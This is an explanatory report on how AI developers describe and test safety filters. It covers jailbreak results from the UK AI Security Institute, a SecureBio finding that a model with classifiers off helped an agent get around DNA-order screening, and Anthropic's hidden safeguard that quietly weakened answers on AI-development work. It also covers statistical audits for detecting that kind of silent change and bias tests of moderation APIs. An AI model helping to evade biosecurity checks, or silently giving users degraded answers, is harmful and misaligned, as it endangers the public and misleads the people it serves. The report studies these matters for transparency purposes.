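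OpenAI does publish both kinds of error for the model's own refusals. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe biology prompts in OpenAI's tests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It also wrongly refused 2.2% of benign prompts, double Sol's rate of 1.1%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression.

The Astra card also includes a test of the whole pipeline by SecureBio, an outside organisation that assesses biological risks from AI. SecureBio used BioTIER, its own set of harmful and benign biology questions. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include evasive answers that a jury of models counted as refusals. The filters' share of the 4.7% can't be found by subtracting Astra's 2.2%, because the two tests used different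 questions.

### What the test data represent

OpenAI warns that many of its scores come from prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how often models fail in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also published an estimate based on real conversations with an earlier model. It expected 99.9534% of answers to comply with its harassment policy without any other safeguards, which leaves about 466 violations per million answers for those safeguards to catch. The estimate does not cover how many they do catch.

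In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak that the company found with automated tools succeeded on 83% of cybersecurity tasks when the filters did not block anything. It succeeded on 10% with blocking, and on none after further changes. The comparison isolates the filters' effect, but only against one attack, which OpenAI had already studied before it made the final changes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards much more easily. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block each one, but the institute expected that more testing would reveal similar attacks. Its testers could read the safety reasoner's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and they received the classifiers' labels in real time. Real attackers have none of this access, so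 the institute's speed probably overstates how easily an ordinary user could do the same.

Four private testing organisations had broadly similar access to Astra's safeguards, including feedback on which stage had blocked a request. They found no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's rules and left the model capable enough to be dangerous.

OpenAI revises its cards after publication. It updated the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting some health scores and adding three products. Two of these, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, use the safeguards described in the GPT-5.6 card, so their customers need to read that older card to learn about the filters.

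### A weakness that only appeared with the filters off

OpenAI's current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows how much an overall refusal rate can hide. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one with the biology classifiers switched off and one with neither filters nor trained biology safeguards. In one test, the model's task as an agent was to get around the checks DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders.

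Every version with the production filters refused all of these requests. With the biology classifiers off, the first version refused only 2.1%, although earlier OpenAI models had refused 100% in the same condition. The first version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought this help could still transfer to a dangerous sequence.

Nobody could have found this by testing the finished product, which refused every test request. SecureBio had access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers, and released the model on November 17. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals matter even when the classifiers work, because an attacker might get past them or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted customers.

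OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day it released the models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card reports that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after the models became easier to jailbreak, and that it strengthened protections against distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competitor.

### xAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek

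xAI describes its filters much more briefly. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) names input filters for biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trained them on a mixture of synthetic and real data, and used Grok itself to produce attacks on them. For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. A phrase like that could describe a filter that misses one request in ten or one in a thousand. The word "direct" also leaves out disguised requests, which a determined attacker would be likely to use.

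The same card gives precise figures elsewhere, which suggest that chat tests make the model look safer than it is. Grok 4.20 violated xAI's rules on 0% of harmful chat requests, after rounding, and on 1% or 2% when a user tried to jailbreak it. On AgentHarm, which gives an AI agent harmful tasks to carry out with tools, the violation rate was 30%. xAI wrote that it was considering further measures, such as real-time monitoring.

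xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has whole chapters on cybersecurity and on biology and chemistry. An outside test by LatchBio, a biology software company, attributes the current version's good results on biosecurity mainly to the model and not to input classifiers or other flags. Grok 4.6 had the best combined score LatchBio had measured for refusing disguised dangerous tasks and completing routine ones. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done considerably worse. A customer who knows only the model's name therefore can't tell which of these results applies.

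xAI says it considers wrongful refusals of routine biology work as serious a risk as helping someone with malicious aims. On that view, a filter's false-positive rate deserves as much prominence as its detection rate.

Google's cards have been less informative about filters. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says such cards are meant to provide "essential information", including known limitations and ways of reducing risk. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of reports on models from 2025, found that Google DeepMind's report said almost nothing about safeguards, not even that the company used classifiers to block harmful answers. It also criticised xAI for mentioning filters against chemical and biological weapons without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

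Meta's Llama 4 is different because anyone can download the model and run it without a filter. In its 2025 card for Llama 4, Meta tells developers to add their own safeguards and recommends several that it makes, including the classifier Llama Guard. Test results for Llama 4 therefore apply to a particular operator's set-up, which Meta may know nothing about.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, described the filter on its R1 chatbot in detail in material published with a 2025 paper in *Nature*. The service checks each user message against a list of keywords. It sends any conversation with a match to another DeepSeek model, V3, which decides whether the service should withdraw the answer. DeepSeek published the instructions it gives V3, and V3's weights are public, so outsiders can run this second stage themselves. In the real service, however, V3 reviews only conversations that the keyword list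 has flagged.

The table compares the cards and reports for which there is evidence about filter performance. "Not stated" refers to the passages about filters.

| Developer and model | Filters described | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Tester and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Topic classifiers, safety reasoner, activation classifiers | Biology 94.8%, cybersecurity 80.6% | Not stated | OpenAI, on difficult real and synthetic cases |
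| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The same types, plus a monitor for misbehaving agents | 82.9% in biology, all layers together | 4.7% in biology, all layers together | SecureBio, on BioTIER |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Input filter | "Almost all" direct chemical and biological requests | Not stated | xAI; data not stated |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 report | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only the second row includes both kinds of error. Those figures come from an outside organisation and cover the model's refusals and the filters together. None of these documents gives both error rates for the filters alone, which a developer would need to tell whether the filters or the model caused most of the wrongful refusals.

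### What developers learn when a filter blocks a request

System cards describe performance across many requests. A developer whose request has failed has to rely on the fields in the API's response, where OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each disclose different information.

In OpenAI's Chat Completions API, a stop reason of "content_filter" means that a filter removed content. A separate "refusal" field can hold the model's own refusal message. Developers can use these to distinguish some filter blocks from model refusals, but the stop reason doesn't include a category or score. Business customers can also have OpenAI send automatic alerts when the monitor for misbehaving agents detects a possible problem.

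Google's Gemini API reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different fields. A block reason in the prompt feedback means the request never got an answer, while a safety-related finish reason means the filter stopped an answer. The response can also include ratings of the content in four categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content), on a scale from negligible to high.

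Developers can adjust the filters for these four categories. For Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, Google leaves them off by default. Other filters always apply, including those against child sexual abuse material. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes the default setup as the model plus "non-configurable filters", with an independent layer of protection alongside the model's own training. It discloses the separate filters much more clearly than the 2025 report on the model did.

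On Azure, Microsoft's filters block content according to its severity rating. Customers can change the level at which each filter blocks, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off completely. The jailbreak detector reports only whether it found an attempt.

A "high" rating can mean different things at Google and Microsoft, so researchers can't compare the two directly. Gemini's basic rating estimates how likely the content is to be unsafe, while Microsoft's estimates how serious the harm would be. A mild insult, for example, can be very likely to count as harassment but do little harm. An ambiguous question about poison can be probably safe, yet the harm would be serious if it weren't.

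These fields are most useful for filters that customers can adjust. A customer can run a set of harmless prompts at two settings and count how many more the stricter one blocks. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a filter that is always on. At best, they can tell from the response that the filter acted.

### Filters that anyone can download

Some companies also release safety classifiers with open weights, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer gives it a written policy and a piece of text, and it returns a verdict with its reasoning. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are also open-weight safety classifiers. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between "safe" and "unsafe", and each operator can decide whether to block text with that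 label.

Researchers can run tests on these classifiers that they cannot run on production filters. They can change one sentence of the policy, run the same 10,000 texts again and see which verdicts change. The weights stay the same, so another team can repeat the test a year later. The written reasoning can also suggest why a classifier flagged a harmless text, although a model's stated reasons do not always match what determined its verdict.

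gpt-oss-safeguard matters for OpenAI's own services because OpenAI describes the safety reasoner behind Astra as "similar" to it. Similar models can still make different decisions. OpenAI trained the production version specially for the job, and it applies detailed rules that the UK AI Security Institute was allowed to read but the public was not. The activation classifiers cannot run on the downloaded filter at all, because they depend on the internal activations of Astra itself.

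The safety reasoner also sees only the conversations that an earlier stage passes to it. If the first stage passes on 90% of harmful conversations and the reasoner catches 95% of those, the two together catch 85.5%. Someone who tested a perfect copy of the reasoner alone would conclude that the service misses 5% of harmful conversations, when it really misses 14.5%. The same test would overstate false positives, because a harmless conversation has to be flagged twice before the service blocks it. Tests of gpt-oss-safeguard are therefore good evidence about that type of filter but poor evidence about ChatGPT's error rates.

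### Two indexes that grade disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, is one of two regular rankings that compare companies' openness about safety. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM received 95, and xAI received 14.

Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from the same edition, lists a question for each indicator, any answer the company has disclosed, and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. For the web crawler indicator, a company has to name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out. Companies get credit for specific statements whether or not outsiders can verify them, so a precise but false claim about a filter could earn a point that admitting "we don't know" would not.

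The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, relies more on judgement. A panel of experts reads the evidence on each company and awards letter grades in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, no company got more than a C+ overall. The panel can consider whether the evidence is convincing, which the Stanford index mostly can't. But the overall grade also covers areas such as governance and plans for much more powerful AI, so readers can learn little from it about the quality of a company's filters.

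### What the EU and California require

Publishing information about safeguards is no longer entirely voluntary. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

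The safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", such as by helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It lists filtering inputs and outputs as a possible safeguard. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model, including its safeguards. They must publish a summary, with a high-level description of the safeguards, only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would make the safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information.

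California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They can include this information in a system card instead of a separate document.

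Neither set of rules requires a company to publish a filter's detection rate or false-positive rate. Both focus on extreme harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Wrongly blocking questions about suicide or sexual health falls outside that definition, however many users it affects.

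California's SB 53 lets companies redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Its conditions for redaction are stricter than those in the public part of the EU code. A company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A claim that a filter stops "almost all" requests for help with chemical weapons could fall under that rule, but the state's attorney general would need the underlying test results to prove it misleading, and SB 53 does not require the company to publish them.

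## The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic disclosed one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards only in section 1.5 of the model's 319-page system card, where most users could miss it. The safeguard covered the development of frontier language models, and users would get no sign when it acted. When Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, its launch announcement did not mention it. The announcement listed three subjects that the model's classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests on these subjects, and Anthropic promised that users "will be informed whenever this occurs".

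### From launch to apology

In the system card, Anthropic said it was worried about helping other developers build powerful AI systems without adequate safeguards. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), building systems that spread training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical restriction would also affect the people most willing to break those terms.

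Fable 5 would still answer requests like these, but less effectively. The day after the launch, the software developer Simon Willison published *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), which quoted the passage, including the statement that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". He credited another writer, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the passage, and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

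Many AI researchers were furious. According to The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the safeguard "secret sabotage", and Anthropic apologised on June 11. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company telling Wired that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason.

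Anthropic revised the card the same day and noted the change in a list of corrections. The current version of the *System Card* (2026) describes the same visible treatment for all four subjects.

On June 12, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US government export-control directive. Outsiders therefore had about three days to study the model in roughly its launch form.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

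The original card named three methods that the hidden safeguard might use. The simplest is *prompt modification*, in which software changes the user's request, or adds instructions to it, before the model reads it. For example, the software might add an instruction to keep the advice general. The user still sees the original request.

*Steering vectors* change the model's internal activations, the same lists of numbers that Anthropic's probes read. Researchers can make a steering vector by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of text and subtracting one average from the other. While the model writes, the system adds a multiple of the result:

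new activations = *a* + *cv*

Here *a* is the original list of activations, *v* is the steering vector, and *c* is a number that sets the strength. A suitable vector can make a model more formal, more hesitant, or less capable in a subject without changing its weights.

*Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the originals alone. In a common version, the system adds the product of two narrow matrices, *B* and *A*, to a large matrix of weights, *W*:

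new weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, *B* and *A* together contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An add-on this small takes little storage, and a server can apply it to only some requests.

All three methods change the probabilities from which the model picks each word, and the output is ordinary text. The response has no error code or stop reason like those other providers return when a filter blocks something. The model name in the response would also be correct, because Fable 5 wrote the answer. The original card ruled out rerouting ("Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model"), although Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described the safeguard as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model.

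A poorly made modification can still have noticeable effects. In the card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in the model. With the launched version, the model showed no more apparent distress than it did unmodified. Users might well have noticed the prototypes' failures, but Anthropic had probably dealt with the most obvious ones before release.

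### The 0.03% estimate

The original card estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations". Willison and Mowshowitz both quote these figures. The revised card omits them and says only that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research".

Three requests in 10,000 is a small share of all traffic, but the share would have been much larger for the organisations concerned. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have altered 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3% of the traffic, it would have altered 1%. Anthropic did not say how much traffic they sent.

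The figure was also a forecast, separate from the under-5% figure for sessions with a visible fallback. Mowshowitz reports that many people on Twitter were confident the true rate was much higher. Nobody outside Anthropic could count the altered answers, so outsiders could not support or refute that claim.

### Why Anthropic hid it

Anthropic said on ClaudeDevs, its X account for developers, that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so according to the statement Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives". Willison and Mowshowitz both reproduce the statement.

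The argument for hiding the safeguard is that a notice would help people get around it. If a notice appears whenever the classifier acts, someone who wants forbidden help can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the company has to block a wide range of similar requests, most of them harmless. Without a notice, the person can't easily tell whether the new wording worked, so the classifier can block fewer harmless requests. Mowshowitz calls a visible downgrade an "oracle" for attackers. He thinks the hidden version was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged by the answers alone.

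The argument is serious, but it applies at least as well to cybersecurity and biology, where Anthropic chose visible filters and accepted many false positives even though it regarded misuse as dangerous. One reason to treat those fields differently is that a hidden mistake could do more harm there. For example, a security team that received a deliberately weak code review might conclude that its software was safe. But AI researchers face a milder form of the same problem, since they might abandon a good idea because a weakened model implemented it badly.

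It is also unclear how long the secrecy would have worked against the intended targets. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said these were mainly foreign adversaries, who can ignore its terms of service and replace banned accounts. They could learn from the system card that the safeguard existed, though not which requests triggered it. A large laboratory could have given Fable 5 and its rivals the same engineering tasks and looked for places where Fable did unexpectedly badly. An independent auditor would have needed much the same method, usually with less money. So if the safeguard was hidden too well for a rival laboratory to find, an auditor would probably have missed it too.

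### What users and testers lost

Critics' first objection was that users could not report mistakes they couldn't see. After the reversal, Anthropic asked people to report wrongly flagged requests through a command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button in the apps or an appeal form for API customers. These channels would not have been much use while the safeguard was hidden, because a user who got a poor answer would not have known whether the safeguard or the model had caused it. Anthropic would have had to find false positives without users' help.

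Hidden changes also make outside evaluations of a model less reliable. Suppose the safeguard affects 20 of a benchmark's 100 engineering tasks and cuts the model's success rate on those from 50% to 25%. If the model solves half of the other 80, its overall score falls from 50% to 45%. Chance alone can easily move a score on 100 tasks by five points, so the testers would have no reason to suspect a safeguard. The score they published would understate the unmodified model's ability and overstate how well the model performs on the affected subject. When fallbacks are visible, testers can count the affected runs, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench, and report them separately.

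Another objection was that Anthropic could have widened the safeguard without anyone noticing. A company can change a classifier's threshold or a steering vector's strength on its servers without releasing a new model. Outsiders can at least check for changes to a visible filter by sending the same harmless prompts each month. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August, anyone with an old set of prompts could see which ones now got through. They could also test the limits of the change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology stayed in place.

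Some critics were more worried about the company's motives. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was misleading its users. He accepted that it was entitled to use the visible filters, even if they were frustratingly sensitive. But he asked why AI research requests didn't get the same visible downgrade, and saw the difference as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. He said he could no longer trust the model for his own work.

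Mowshowitz was more sympathetic to Anthropic's aims and thought it had every right to keep rivals from using Fable 5 to build competing models. But he considered the hidden method unacceptable because people would worry about far more requests than it affected. He argued that if the safeguard altered 0.03% of requests but people worried about it on 3%, the result would be much worse than a visible downgrade on 0.3%. Users affected by a visible downgrade would at least know they were getting Opus 4.8, which he considers a good model.

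Mowshowitz also pointed out that every AI company inhibits some answers in ways that users cannot see. Companies can train a model to avoid sexual or violent material, for instance, without any notice to users. That weakens the claim that Anthropic had done something entirely new. But trained inhibitions are part of the model that everyone tests, and they stay the same until the company updates it. Anthropic could at any time have adjusted a safeguard that acts while the model is running, possibly for only some customers.

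### The price of making it visible

Anthropic warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests, at least until it improved the classifiers, but did not say how many more. Mowshowitz's figure of 0.3%, ten times the original estimate, was only an illustration. By September, Anthropic claimed in its billing rules that this category had few false positives, but again gave no figure.

The trade-off therefore seems real, though nobody outside Anthropic can measure it. Researchers with harmless requests probably became more likely to lose access to Fable 5 for those requests, but they would see when this happened and could report it or use another company's model.

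### Could outsiders have discovered it?

Engadget's account suggests that researchers noticed odd behaviour in Fable 5, but Willison and Mowshowitz both trace the discovery to the system card. If Anthropic had left the safeguard out of the card, outsiders would have had to infer it from the model's answers.

Researchers have developed statistical tests for a related problem, *model substitution*, in which a provider sells access to one model and secretly uses another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that customers cannot easily verify a provider's claims without access to the weights or the servers. The usual worry is that a company hosting an open-weight model will answer some requests with a cheaper model to save money.

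*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares the service with a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and many from the copy. The auditor scores each answer by how far down its words tend to appear in the copy's list of likely next words, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's. If it scores higher than 87 of the copy's 100 answers, its rank is 0.87. When the service and the copy are the same model, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so ranks that bunch together suggest that the service differs from the copy.

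The researchers tried the test on services that had added hidden instructions to the prompt, fine-tuned the model, or replaced it completely. Such tests can therefore detect the kinds of change made by two of the three methods in Anthropic's card, at least when the change applies widely and the auditor has a trusted copy of the model.

Honest services differ too, which makes detection harder. They may use different settings for randomness, discourage repetition or add a standard instruction of their own. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. For each answer, the claimed model calculates how surprising every token is (the negative logarithm of its probability) and how surprising it would expect a token to be at that point. The score for the whole answer is:

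*z* = sum of (surprise − expected surprise) / √(sum of variances)

The auditor first adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the batch's scores centre on zero, which removes most of the differences that affect every answer. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and flags the service if there are more than normal variation in an honest service would explain. In the main experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

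Mei and colleagues tested it on 26 ordinary services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B, and it wrongly flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often it caught a service that secretly used an older model, Qwen3.6-27B, for some of its answers. The requests resembled ordinary use, with answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Share of answers from the older model | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
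|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 19% | 30% |
| 10% | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| 25% | 82% | 98% | 100% |

Models from other families were easier to catch. Two earlier tests, including an adapted version of the one by Zhu and colleagues, never detected 10% substitution in the main comparison with 200 requests, with their thresholds set to tolerate the same range of honest services. But when the older Qwen answers came from the developer's own platform instead of another provider, the new test caught at most 7% of cases with long answers, even if a quarter of the answers were substitutes.

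The test can also detect a hidden prompt without showing whether it does any harm. One service that openly adds a system prompt failed 79% of audits that used short answers and 99% of those that used long ones. An auditor who got the same result from a provider that didn't disclose its prompt would know something had changed, but not whether the provider was restricting the model or just telling it to be polite.

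### Why a narrow trigger is hard to detect

Zhu and colleagues describe a service that uses two models with a formula that also fits Fable 5's hidden safeguard:

service's answers = (1 − *q*(*x*)) × normal model + *q*(*x*) × altered model

Here *q*(*x*) is the chance that prompt *x* gets the altered version. If the safeguard altered about 0.03% of requests, *q* was close to zero for recipes, essays and most programming, and perhaps close to one for a detailed request about a pretraining pipeline. An auditor who sent 400 typical requests would get 0.12 altered answers on average and would have an 89% chance of getting none, so being able to recognize every altered answer would not help much.

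Auditors who already suspected that the restriction covered training language models could send only prompts on that subject, and nearly every answer might then be altered. But they would still need a trusted copy of the normal model for comparison. Fable 5's weights are secret, so nobody outside Anthropic could run the tests designed for open models. Mythos 5 has the same weights, but only a small group of approved partners could use it, and an auditor would first have to confirm that Anthropic had not applied the same restriction to it.

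Outsiders could not reliably detect the safeguard by comparing Fable 5's answers with one another. Answers about training infrastructure would differ from answers about web design even without a safeguard, because the questions are different. Sending the same question from two accounts would reveal a safeguard that treated the accounts differently, but not one that weakened both answers equally.

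The remaining option is to test how well the model does its work. An auditor would need roughly 385 independent trials each of the normal and altered models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 50% to 40%. Without the normal version, an auditor could at best look for an unexpected pattern across subjects. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. If Fable's lead had disappeared only on tasks about building language models, auditors would have had good reason to be suspicious. But they could not have proved that Anthropic was responsible, since models often perform unevenly across subjects for reasons that even their developers don't understand.

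Without the disclosure, outsiders would have been very unlikely to identify the safeguard in the three days before the suspension. Given months, they might have come to suspect it with good reason. Outsiders can also only partly verify Anthropic's correction. Users can confirm that the visible filter exists, because they see its notices and the API returns its reasons. When no notice appears, they have to take the company's word that nothing else has changed the answer.

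## Independent tests of moderation APIs

A *moderation API* is a classifier that a company offers as a standalone product. Software sends it a text or an image, and it returns scores for categories such as hate or violence. Forums and news sites use these services to screen comments. Perspective, a free API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021.

Moderation APIs are the easiest layer to test from outside. A tester sends texts that people have already labelled hateful or harmless and compares the API's scores with the labels. No chatbot is involved, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal or which layer caused it. The tester can also replace one word, send the text again and see how the score changes.

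### Five services and five million queries

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used more than five million queries to test five services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation API and Perspective. Its three experiments ran between March and August 2024.

The first experiment measured error rates on four public datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain mostly contain explicit hate. SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, jokes or insinuation, often without a slur or even the group's name. A language model wrote part of ToxiGen. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the false-positive rate (harmless texts flagged) and the second is the false-negative rate (hateful texts missed).

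| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32% / 42% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% (probably a misprint) |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

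Every service missed more hate in the two datasets of implicit hate than in either dataset of explicit hate. Google missed the least overall, but only because it flagged so much. On HateXplain, it flagged more than three-quarters of the harmless texts.

The 2025 paper's ToxiGen figures for OpenAI's filter can't all be right. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so a false positive rate of 5.6% and a false negative rate of 33.2% would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper gives 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), an earlier paper on the same audit, gives rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't fit either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% would match both the accuracy and the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) in the 2025 table, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If so, OpenAI's filter missed more than half of the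 implicit hate, rather than a third.

The 2024 paper covered four services, without Perspective, and called its results preliminary. It had already found that the services missed implicit hate and flagged too much speech about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. Many of its figures reappear unchanged in the 2025 paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the later results. It also questioned Amazon's excellent score on Civil Comments, suggesting that Amazon had trained its filter on that dataset. Perspective has a similar advantage, because its developer, Jigsaw, published the dataset.

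### Swapping one word

Error rates for different groups can be hard to compare, because the texts about one group may be more ambiguous than the texts about another. The second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the identity term. The researchers chose 34 pairs of terms, such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian", and calculated:

gap = score with the majority term − score with the minority term

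Averaged across the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a gap of −0.06. A negative gap means that the sentence scored as more hateful with the minority term. The study repeated this comparison with 25,738 pairs of short artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain.

On every service, terms for LGBTQIA+ people had the most negative gaps. The average gap for "gay" was −0.24, enough to raise a harmless sentence's score from 0.30 to 0.54, over a threshold of 0.50. OpenAI's filter seemed the least biased. Terms for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of hate against Latino and Asian people, which would also explain why some services often missed it.

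In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the neutral minority terms were hateful. A classifier trained on similar texts could learn to treat the term itself as evidence of hate.

In the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP to find which words had caused the mistakes. SHAP estimates how much each word contributed to a text's score by hiding different words and rescoring the text each time. Of the 50 words that contributed most to Google's false positives, 26 were identity terms. The experiment needed over a million queries, which took two weeks of continuous requests because Perspective was limited to one query per second.

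Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives and sorted them by type. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the hate that each service missed. Counter-speech, which criticises a hateful statement and often quotes it, made up 6% to 9% of the false positives. Slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed made up 10% of OpenAI's false positives and none of Google's or Perspective's. Neutral mentions of a group ranged from 6% of false positives for Perspective to 27% for Microsoft.

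These percentages are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure how often a service blocks counter-speech. If counter-speech made up 9% of the false positives but only 1% of the harmless texts, the filter would be flagging it at nine times the average rate. If it also made up 9% of the harmless texts, the filter would be flagging it at the average rate. The paper doesn't report how common each type was among the texts that the services classified correctly.

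### Moving the threshold

The most extreme result for any group came from Google's filter on ToxiGen texts about Jewish people. Of 400 texts, half of them hateful, the filter flagged 385. Even if those included all 200 hateful texts, the other 185 were harmless, so the false-positive rate was at least 92.5%. Only 15 texts were not flagged, so the false-negative rate was at most 7.5%.

Google did much better on the other texts. Across all 7,846 ToxiGen texts in the test, its error rates of 39.1% and 35.5% correspond to about 1,534 harmless texts flagged and 1,393 hateful texts missed. Assuming that the 400 texts about Jewish people were among them, 3,723 harmless and 3,723 hateful texts remain:

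false positives = (1,534 − 185) / 3,723 ≈ 36%

false negatives = (1,393 − 15) / 3,723 ≈ 37%

If a customer tried to fix the difference by raising the threshold for texts about Jewish people until Google flagged only 36% of the harmless ones, the filter would miss about 64% of the hateful ones. This is because Google's scores for this group separate hateful texts from harmless ones poorly. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect filter has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. Google's AUC for this group was 49%, measured on a mixture of the group's texts and randomly chosen ones. With scores that poor, raising the threshold lets through hateful and harmless texts at about the same rate.

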